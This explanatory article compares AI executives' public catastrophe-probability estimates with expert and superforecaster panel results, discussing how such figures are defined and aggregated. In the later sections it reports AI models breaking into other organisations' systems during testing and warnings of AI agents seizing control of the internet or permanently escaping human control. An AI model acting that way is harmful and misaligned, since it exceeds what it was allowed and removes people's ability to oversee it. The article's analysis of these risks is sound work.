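# AI company leaders' stated catastrophe probabilities compared with independent panel estimates

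## What a probability of AI catastrophe measures

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe. "Doom" has no settled meaning: some speakers mean human extinction, while others mean a world in which people survive under the control of machines. Several heads of AI companies have publicly given a percentage. Over the same years, research groups have asked panels of specialists and experienced forecasters carefully worded questions about AI disasters. Newspapers often print the two kinds of estimate side by side, although the questions behind them are rarely the same.

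P(doom) began as forum slang. The programmer Tim Tyler used it in 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often state their beliefs as probabilities. A year later a post there, *Disambiguating Doom*, argued that people used the word too loosely. The term reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of disaster. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios noted that people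 in AI labs can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that hardly anyone outside would board a plane at those odds.

### The four parts of a risk figure

To interpret a probability of AI catastrophe, a reader must know the outcome, the horizon (the date by which the outcome must occur), the condition (whatever the forecaster assumes will happen first) and the causal role that AI must have played. A statement such as "My P(doom) is 5%" leaves out all of this. A complete estimate appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2050, given rapid AI progress by 2030.

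Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe cover very different time horizons. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), found people using "p(doom)" for death by AI within five to ten years and also within 80 to 200 years. If the risk were constant over time, a 10% chance per decade would add up to about 55% over 75 years, while a 10% chance over the whole 75 years would come to only 1.4% per decade. Real risk is unlikely to be so even, since most of it may fall in the years when AI first surpasses people, but the calculation shows roughly how far apart two speakers who both say "10%" can be.

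King's list also included death soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) and death soon after superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. These are conditional probabilities, and a person can hold a high one together with a low overall figure. If progress can only be rapid or slow, the relation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe given rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe given slow)

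The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. Someone who accepts both estimates and thinks rapid progress is 30% likely would put the overall chance at 4.4%, while someone who accepts them but thinks rapid progress is 80% likely would put it at 8.4%. A single P(doom) figure doesn't show that these two people disagree only about how fast AI will progress.

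A probability of AI catastrophe also depends on human choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, wants any such number to be conditional on what people do about the risk (reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*). A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that without this condition the figure looks like a constant of physics, when effective global regulation might lower it a great deal. Policy analysts Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would change that chance.

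A probability of AI catastrophe also depends on which causes count. *What is "p(doom)"?* separates people who count only disasters from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, from people who also count misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares two forecasting questions, one requiring 100,000 deaths and the other a million, and finds a higher probability for the second. That question also counted misuse and economic damage, which probably explains the result.

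Even a careful definition of an AI-caused catastrophe leaves hard cases. The prediction-market question *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems* requires AI to be the primary cause, judged by who is legally or morally at fault. The collapse of a bridge designed by an AI system might or might not count, depending on whether human engineers had reviewed the plans. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about how to distinguish AI catastrophes from others. Some thought AI would soon be so entangled with everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks.

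### A ladder of outcomes

Estimates of AI catastrophe refer to outcomes ranging from a bad industrial accident to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute defines two of these outcomes exactly. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute about its 2022 forecasting tournament, gives the wording it used to define extinction.

| Outcome | Definition or phrase | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
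| Things "go really badly" | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Axios: things go "really, really badly" | Nothing agreed |
| Major harm event | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | A count of deaths or dollars |
| Catastrophe (10% threshold) | Within five years, deaths claim more than a tenth of everyone who was living at the outset | A count of deaths |
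| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity survives but lastingly loses control of its future | A judgement, perhaps a disputed one |
| Extinction | Human population falls below 5,000 (2022 tournament) | A count of survivors |

Amodei's phrase ranks lowest because it sets the weakest requirement, but a listener could place it at any level. The gaps between the other levels are very uneven. Ten per cent of today's population is about 800 million people, some 16 million times the 50 deaths that make a major harm event. Unsurprisingly, the institute's median expert thought the smaller event more likely than not by 2050 and the larger one unlikely.

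The word "catastrophic" does not identify a fixed level of severity. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, applies it to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by that definition but only a major harm event in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and it would fall far below the 10% threshold.

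Permanent disempowerment is hard to rank alongside outcomes defined by deaths because it need not involve any. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same P(doom), one of whom expects extinction while the other expects a slow loss of control in which no one dies. Preventing these two outcomes would plausibly take different measures. Mass death can also occur without permanent disempowerment. *Disambiguating Doom* gives the example of a nuclear war that kills billions but from which humanity recovers. A forecast for deaths can therefore be higher or lower than a forecast for loss of control, and neither can substitute for the other.

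Much of the literature groups the two most severe outcomes together as existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined that sense of the term, which *Extinction of the human species* paraphrases as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that human extinction alone is not an adequate definition, in part because humanity will eventually die out, and an end in the very distant future is different from a catastrophe. Estimates of existential risk are therefore not directly comparable with estimates of extinction alone. Hadshar warns against comparing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate with the tournament's extinction forecasts, since Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and uses 2120 where the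 tournament used 2100.

The effect of the choice of question is clearest when the same people answer two different ones. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

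### Median and mean

Researchers produce a panel estimate by asking many people the same defined question and combining their answers. Most panel estimates use the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. On AI risk, the median and the mean (the average) can differ severalfold.

Suppose nine people on an invented panel gave these chances of extinction by 2100: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 30% and 70%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 12.5%, more than twice as high as seven of the nine answers. If the most worried member moved from 70% to 99%, the mean would rise to 15.7% and the median would stay at 2%. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so when most answers are near zero, any answer far from the rest must be much higher.

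Both figures are valid averages. The median describes a typical member and is little affected by a few extreme or careless answers, which is why most panels report it, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried members are. A reader who thought each of the nine equally likely to be right would have to use the mean, because a one-in-nine chance that the 70% answer is correct adds almost eight percentage points by itself. A newspaper that quotes the mean of one survey and the median of another can make opinions seem far apart when they are not.

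### Probability without precedent

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about three in ten of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. This reading treats a probability as a frequency, which doesn't work for extinction because, as *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, humanity has never gone extinct.

A P(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes that a catastrophe will happen. Someone who gives 10% to an AI catastrophe should find it exactly as plausible as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. Economists often use bets to measure beliefs, but this doesn't work for extinction because nobody who bet on it could ever collect. Subjective probabilities must also be consistent with each other. For example, a person who gives 5% to extinction by 2050 and 3% to extinction by 2100 has made a mistake, regardless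 of what happens. But a person can give a catastrophe 0.1% or 50% without contradicting anything else they believe.

Waiting for the outcome would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 20%. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if humanity went extinct. If humanity survived, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by only 99 to 80, because the first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%. Someone who started with no preference between them would then be only 55% confident that the first had the better number.

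Hadshar expects it to take many decades to learn which of the 2022 forecasts were more accurate, and notes that nobody has tested superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments, over such long periods. Sarma and colleagues find that the wider field also lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Questions that resolve sooner help only modestly. The adversarial collaboration estimated that one of its best questions, due to resolve in 2030, would close about 5% of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

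Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts must list large-scale harms before they can assign probabilities to them, and that no analyst has yet anticipated many of the risks from advanced AI. An estimate built up from known scenarios may therefore be too low even if the arithmetic is correct. Hinton, who has also offered a probability, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

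### The charge of vagueness

King concludes from this ambiguity that people who want to reduce the risk should stop using the term P(doom). A number sounds precise, so listeners do not notice that they are guessing at its meaning. A reader of King's post gave the example of two people who both expect that humanity will probably lose control to AI. One counts that as doom and says 90%. The other takes "doom" to mean that everybody dies, so says 5% and concludes that building AI is worth the risk. Both come away believing that they expect very different futures. Yudkowsky adds that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen, that most have no training in calibration, and that people now use the number socially like an astrological sign.

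Defenders concede most of this but argue that ordinary words are worse. "Some risk" could mean one in a thousand or one in two, and people read words such as "probably" and "unlikely" differently. For this reason, the post that reproduces Yudkowsky's complaint recommends giving a range in numbers. *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the more modest claim that the answer helps sort people. Someone who says less than 1% and someone who says 80% need different conversations, and either answer invites the question "why?".

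One of King's readers doubted even this, because guesses so crude could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make nearly every answer compatible with every other. The objection is overstated, because large errors are better measured in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1%, and odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53%. That range is wide, but it excludes both the one-in-ten-thousand figures of the firmest sceptics and the near-certainty of the most alarmed.

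A rough number carries more information than "some risk", provided that the listener knows which outcome the speaker had in mind, but it cannot support finer comparisons. One person's 10% and another's 25% may differ entirely because the two had different time horizons or ideas of doom in mind, and the only way to tell is to check the wording of both statements.

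## What company leaders have said

The heads of AI companies have given most of their risk figures in interviews with journalists or podcast hosts, often in a single sentence. The wording depends a good deal on the question. The table lists the main public statements by date, including several without a number. The last column shows which parts of a complete risk figure (outcome, time horizon, condition and the causal role of AI) the speaker made clear.

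| Speaker | Date | Figure | What the figure or remark was about | Parts made clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | May 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction soon after human-level AI | Outcome, horizon, condition |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic chief executive | July 2023 | 10% or 20% | "This will go wrong" | None |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Causes; outcome roughly |
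| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind chief executive | February 2024 | None (above zero) | P(doom) | None |
| Elon Musk, xAI founder | March 2024 | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | Outcome |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes people out | Outcome |
| Sundar Pichai, Google chief executive | June 2025 | None | Underlying risk "actually pretty high" | None |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic co-founder | July 2025 | 0–10% | An extremely bad outcome | Outcome roughly |
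| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI chief executive | October 2025 | None (above zero) | P(doom) | None |
| Amodei | June 2026 | 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse" | Outcome roughly |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic team lead | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Outcome, horizon |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | September 2026 | None | Irreversible loss of control, very soon | Outcome; horizon roughly |

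### Dario Amodei

Amodei has put a number on the risk at least four times, wording the outcome differently each time. The first was in July 2023 at a Fortune conference in Utah, where the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, reports that Amodei sorted the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Bias and misinformation came first. Within a couple of years, people might use better models to do serious harm in fields such as biology. Later, systems that act on their own might become hard to stop, with existential risk at the extreme end of this last group. When Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but added that "there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

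Kahn's second question was about Amodei's general outlook, and the answer covers AI development as a whole. Amodei had just described several kinds of harm, with existential danger only as the extreme of one of them, so "go wrong" probably includes much besides extinction. He gave no date and said only that the most serious risks would not arrive tomorrow.

That October, on a podcast hosted by the investor Logan Bartlett, Amodei moved to the range now usually quoted, 10–25%. This was his estimate of the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. It combined failures of the models themselves, misuse by people or states, and conflict between them that AI might set off. His better-known later remarks are all less clear about what the figure includes.

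By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had presented Amodei's 10–25% range as an estimate of human extinction. It put the range beside Musk's 20% and told readers that the makers of AI see a one in ten, maybe one in five, chance that it wipes out the species. Amodei's range was for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which could leave billions of people alive.

The 25% figure dates from September 2025, when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his "(p)doom number". According to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly*, Amodei replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

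Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, so a future with mass unemployment, or one in which AI merely disappoints, has to count as either good or bad. Either he was speaking loosely, which is likely enough on a stage, or "really, really badly" is a very broad category. He also talked about national security and jobs, which suggests the category is broad. He did not say how much of the 25% was extinction. If a third of his bad futures ended in extinction, his probability of extinction would be about 8%, and if a tenth did, it would be 2.5%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* presented the whole 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster".

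Amodei's published views on how people discuss AI risk probably explain why he dislikes the term P(doom) but still answers the question. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) urges people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

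In June 2026, Amodei discussed the range again in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. In the summary that accompanies the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirms a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse" and argues that Anthropic's actions lower that chance more than they raise it. Huxiu's Chinese account of the interview, *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), adds that the company's measures cannot reduce the risk to zero. His argument compares the probability of collapse with and without Anthropic, but the summaries give neither figure. The 10–25% estimate covers AI from all developers.

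The simplest reading of these figures is that Amodei's estimate has stayed the same since October 2023. If each range is plotted at its midpoint, the figures rise from 15% to 25% and then fall to about 17%, but there is little reason to think his estimate changed. The October 2023 range already went up to 25%, and a speaker pressed for one number may give one end of a range.

It is surprising that Amodei's range stayed so steady, given that by June 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model, Mythos, from public release because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Perhaps good news about safety cancelled out the bad. Or perhaps he uses the range as a standing label for "serious, though probably not what will happen" and repeats it without recalculating. It isn't clear from his remarks which explanation is right. The missing time horizon makes it harder to tell, because if he had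 set an end date, his estimate should have drifted as that date approached.

### Other leaders who have given a number

Musk's 10–20% refers to a more clearly defined outcome than any of Amodei's figures. At a conference in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. He gave no time frame, and he took the figure from Hinton, so the two men's numbers are largely a single estimate. Press accounts tend to report only the upper end of the range, as "as high as 20%". In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good and that, if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

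Legg gave the oldest figure and, in some ways, the most careful one. In May 2011 he answered written questions on LessWrong, one of which asked for the probability of human extinction from badly designed AI. He replied that it depended on definitions, since extinction within a year of something like human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he offered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. His figure is therefore conditional on human-level AI arriving, and its range is so wide that it mostly reflects his uncertainty. Lists that print it next to figures from 2025 and 2026 don't indicate that it is fifteen years old and predates every system now in use.

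Mann said on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 that he put the chance of an existential or otherwise extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10%. Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with him, gave a range that starts at 10%. They may disagree about the danger or have had different events in mind; their definitions are too loose to tell. Either way, it is hard to give a single figure for Anthropic. The zero in Mann's range presumably means "very small", because someone who assigned a probability of literally zero could never change their mind, whatever the evidence.

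At the other extreme, LeCun put the probability below 0.01% in April 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and said an asteroid was more likely to wipe people out. He has since left the company. His ceiling is one-thousandth of the bottom of Amodei's range. Differences in wording can't explain the whole gap. Even if only one in a hundred of Amodei's bad futures ended in extinction, his lower figure would still imply a 0.1% chance of extinction, ten times LeCun's ceiling.

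Several often-quoted figures come from people who were not running an AI company when they gave them. Emmett Shear gave 5–50% before he served as interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, gave 50% in December 2024, after he had left the company. Jan Leike gave 10–90% in July 2023, when he was an OpenAI employee working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He later moved to Anthropic. With a range that wide, he probably meant only to rule out near-certainty in either direction.

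### Leaders who decline to give a number

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman has not said how likely he thinks extinction is, but in an interview published in October 2025 he described the probability as "big enough to take seriously". Hassabis called it "worth researching really carefully" in February 2024, and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he had no P(doom) number because one would imply a precision that does not exist.

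Lists of P(doom) estimates record both Altman and Hassabis as "above 0%". This is accurate but nearly useless, since LeCun's figure is also above zero and Altman and Hassabis clearly meant to express more concern than LeCun. Hassabis has a fair point about precision, but by declining to give a number, he leaves listeners unable to tell whether he means 1% or 30%, and those two beliefs would justify very different policies.

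Pichai also gave no number, but his remark is more revealing. Fridman raised P(doom) with him on a podcast in June 2025 and put his own estimate at about 10%. Pichai said that he was optimistic about the P(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Newspapers have quoted only the second half, which makes him sound like Amodei. The *Behind the Curtain* column also included his reasoning that the higher the risk becomes, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe.

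Pichai was therefore talking about two probabilities, the chance of disaster if nobody responds and the chance that remains after people do. If the first were 30%, for example, and the response succeeded nine times out of ten, the second would be 3%, and a speaker could truthfully call the situation dangerous and himself an optimist. The argument depends on people noticing the danger in time and being able to act together, and Pichai did not estimate how likely either is.

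Compilations of P(doom) figures include none for the chief executives of Microsoft or Meta, or for the head of any Chinese developer. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, endorsing the view that the risk should be taken seriously without giving a probability. Two of the leaders with published figures are from Anthropic, and the rest are a handful of people unusually willing to discuss the subject in public. An average of their figures would therefore not represent the industry as a whole.

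### The September 2026 episode

Days before the resignation that started the public argument of September 2026, Altman and other OpenAI leaders described AI as moving quickly into a frightening phase that people might not control, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing.

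Jacob Coxon posted his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also alleged that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, but never called it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

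In his post, Coxon gave an outcome and a horizon of a little over three years, but no probability. The post is also a claim about other people's beliefs, so its value depends on whether those people agreed. Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and did not work on safety.

Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September.

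Hubinger leads a research team and is not a chief executive, founder or chief scientist, but his estimate is more clearly defined than any chief executive's. It concerns the death of all humans by about September 2036, so it will be clear by then whether the event has happened. The causal role of AI is less definite, and GDN Online notes that Hubinger did not explain how AI systems might wipe people out. He called the risk from existing models low and said he worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself, so nearly all of his 10% rests on systems that nobody has yet built.

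Hubinger attached no condition to the figure, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, summarised it as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards". That is a different claim, because a forecast that assumes no safeguards should be higher than one that allows for what people will actually do. Maxwell's headline also dropped the "more than". Hubinger gave a minimum, so his statement is consistent with an estimate of either 11% or 60%.

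Hubinger may well be more pessimistic than Amodei, although his figure is lower, because the two were estimating different things. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" at any time. Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, gives a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Since that is only one of the many ways things could go really badly, Hubinger's answer to Amodei's question would have to be at least as high as his own figure, and would probably be much higher.

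Other staff supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems more capable than their overseers, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this and Coxon's allegation about private fear are accurate, executives' public remarks understate what they think. But both men were reporting impressions of colleagues, and neither gave a count. Critics called the warnings fear marketing, timed for the weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

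The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution".

Amodei answered on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. He warned that without more time for safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to the Associated Press story that ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Unlike his 25% figure from 2025, which came with no outcome, time frame or condition, this warning includes all three but has only "might" in place of a probability.

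The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a CBS News interview published the same morning, *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, he said "We need to slow down". Coxon had made several claims at once, about the danger, the companies' conduct and the remedy, and Amodei did not say which he accepted, so the CNN remark does not establish that he endorsed a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. They plainly differed on the remedy. Coxon thought it might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei's essay specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. From this paddo concludes that the two men agreed only about the diagnosis, which seems right but incomplete.

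Altman responded the same weekend. He wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, and that pacing did not mean stopping, though development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He gave no probability. Judging by these statements, both chief executives seem to have thought the danger serious enough to justify some commercial cost, if their rivals bore it too. That concern can't be turned into a percentage, since a slowdown might be worthwhile at a 2% risk or at a 40% risk.

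### Paul Christiano's warnings

Christiano is unusual in helping to oversee one of the companies he is warning about. He formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, and he joined its board and the board's safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control would be a form of permanent disempowerment.

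He treated deaths as a further step. In a statement that Axios quoted, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. This is a chain of conditional claims, and the probability of the final event is the product of the links:

P(most people die this way) = P(superintelligence without robust alignment) × P(loss of control given that) × P(most people die given loss of control)

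"I expect" implies that the second factor is above one half, while "could" implies only that the third is above zero. Christiano's statement gives no probability for the first, that companies will build superintelligence before they know how to align it. With invented values of 30%, 60% and 30%, the result is 5.4%. Raising the first factor to 80% gives 14.4%. Both results are consistent with what Christiano wrote. The death of most people would far exceed the 10% threshold for a catastrophe but fall short of extinction.

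Christiano had been more explicit before he joined the board. In April 2023, when he ran an independent research organisation, he published estimates of about 20% for an AI takeover and nearly 50% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure is much larger because it includes failures that do not involve a takeover. Newspapers at the time reported the 50% as his chance of "doom". In his September 2026 warnings, he describes the danger as very near-term rather than some years after powerful AI arrives, but he gives no percentages to compare with the earlier ones.

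## Forecasting tournaments with superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its researchers spent about six months defining the outcomes, sometimes in as much as three pages. From June to October, 169 people forecast those outcomes, explained their forecasts in writing and argued with each other. Most company leaders, by contrast, gave their figures in a sentence, in reply to a question they had a few seconds to consider. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

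### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. The superforecasters earned that name in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments by making unusually accurate forecasts, over a year or two, about things like foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which counted as experts. Only about 30 of the final 80 were experts on AI.

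Each participant first forecast without seeing anyone else's answers. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the two kinds of team, and everyone revised again. Finally, each merged team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Throughout the tournament, participants wrote rationales totalling more than five million words.

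All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run.

The organisers paid for two things that they could judge fairly directly. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For short-term questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A simple example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a penalty of

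q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 20%, and 0.25 if she plays safe and reports 50%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Such a rule doesn't work for a question about 2100, because hardly anyone would work harder for a bonus due at the end of the century. For long-term questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting what another group will say. Each participant gave a personal forecast, then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the domain experts' answer without seeing either. Participants scored better when these two predictions were closer to the groups' actual answers.

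Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers, relies on that group being good at the task. A forecaster who knows that careful people are studying the same evidence can usually best predict their answer by studying it properly herself. Karger pointed out that this fails with a badly chosen group, because someone predicting a random New Yorker's view of a complicated question might do best by entering 50%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, presents reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for topics that nobody can score objectively.

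Karger and his colleagues tested whether people forecast more accurately when they are paid to predict what superforecasters would say. They asked 1,500 members of the public short-term questions whose answers they could check. A third of the participants gave forecasts without pay, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

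Superforecasters have a track record only on short-term questions, and nobody has one on extinction. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct an error the whole group shares, because it rewards participants for predicting the group's median. A participant who believes the risk is 20% but expects the median to be 1% gets the best score by predicting 1%, even if she is right.

The tournament's headline figures are medians of the participants' own forecasts, and participants were not paid for the accuracy of those forecasts. Among both superforecasters and AI experts, people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' answers, tended to give lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, against 3%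 for all AI experts, although that top fifth was only five people.

The superforecasters scored higher than the experts at predicting other forecasters' answers. If that skill goes with skill at predicting the world, their lower figures deserve more weight. But they scored higher because they were good at predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and they are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long term, but someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

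### The AI forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for AI-caused catastrophe (10% threshold) and extinction.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

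Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the table shows their opinions in 2022 rather than current estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, but that both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

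The AI experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is about eight times as high. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200. Karger argued that the right measure of a gap depends on its use. The ratio matters to anyone who multiplies a probability by the harm a disaster would do, because the result changes in proportion. The percentages themselves matter to anyone who wants to keep a risk below some limit, such as 5%, because the experts' 12% for catastrophe by 2100 is above that limit and the superforecasters' 2.13% is below it.

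A tendency among experts to exaggerate every danger probably doesn't explain their disagreement with superforecasters about AI, because both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. Forecasters can base asteroid estimates on the historical rate of strikes, but they have no comparable record for AI.

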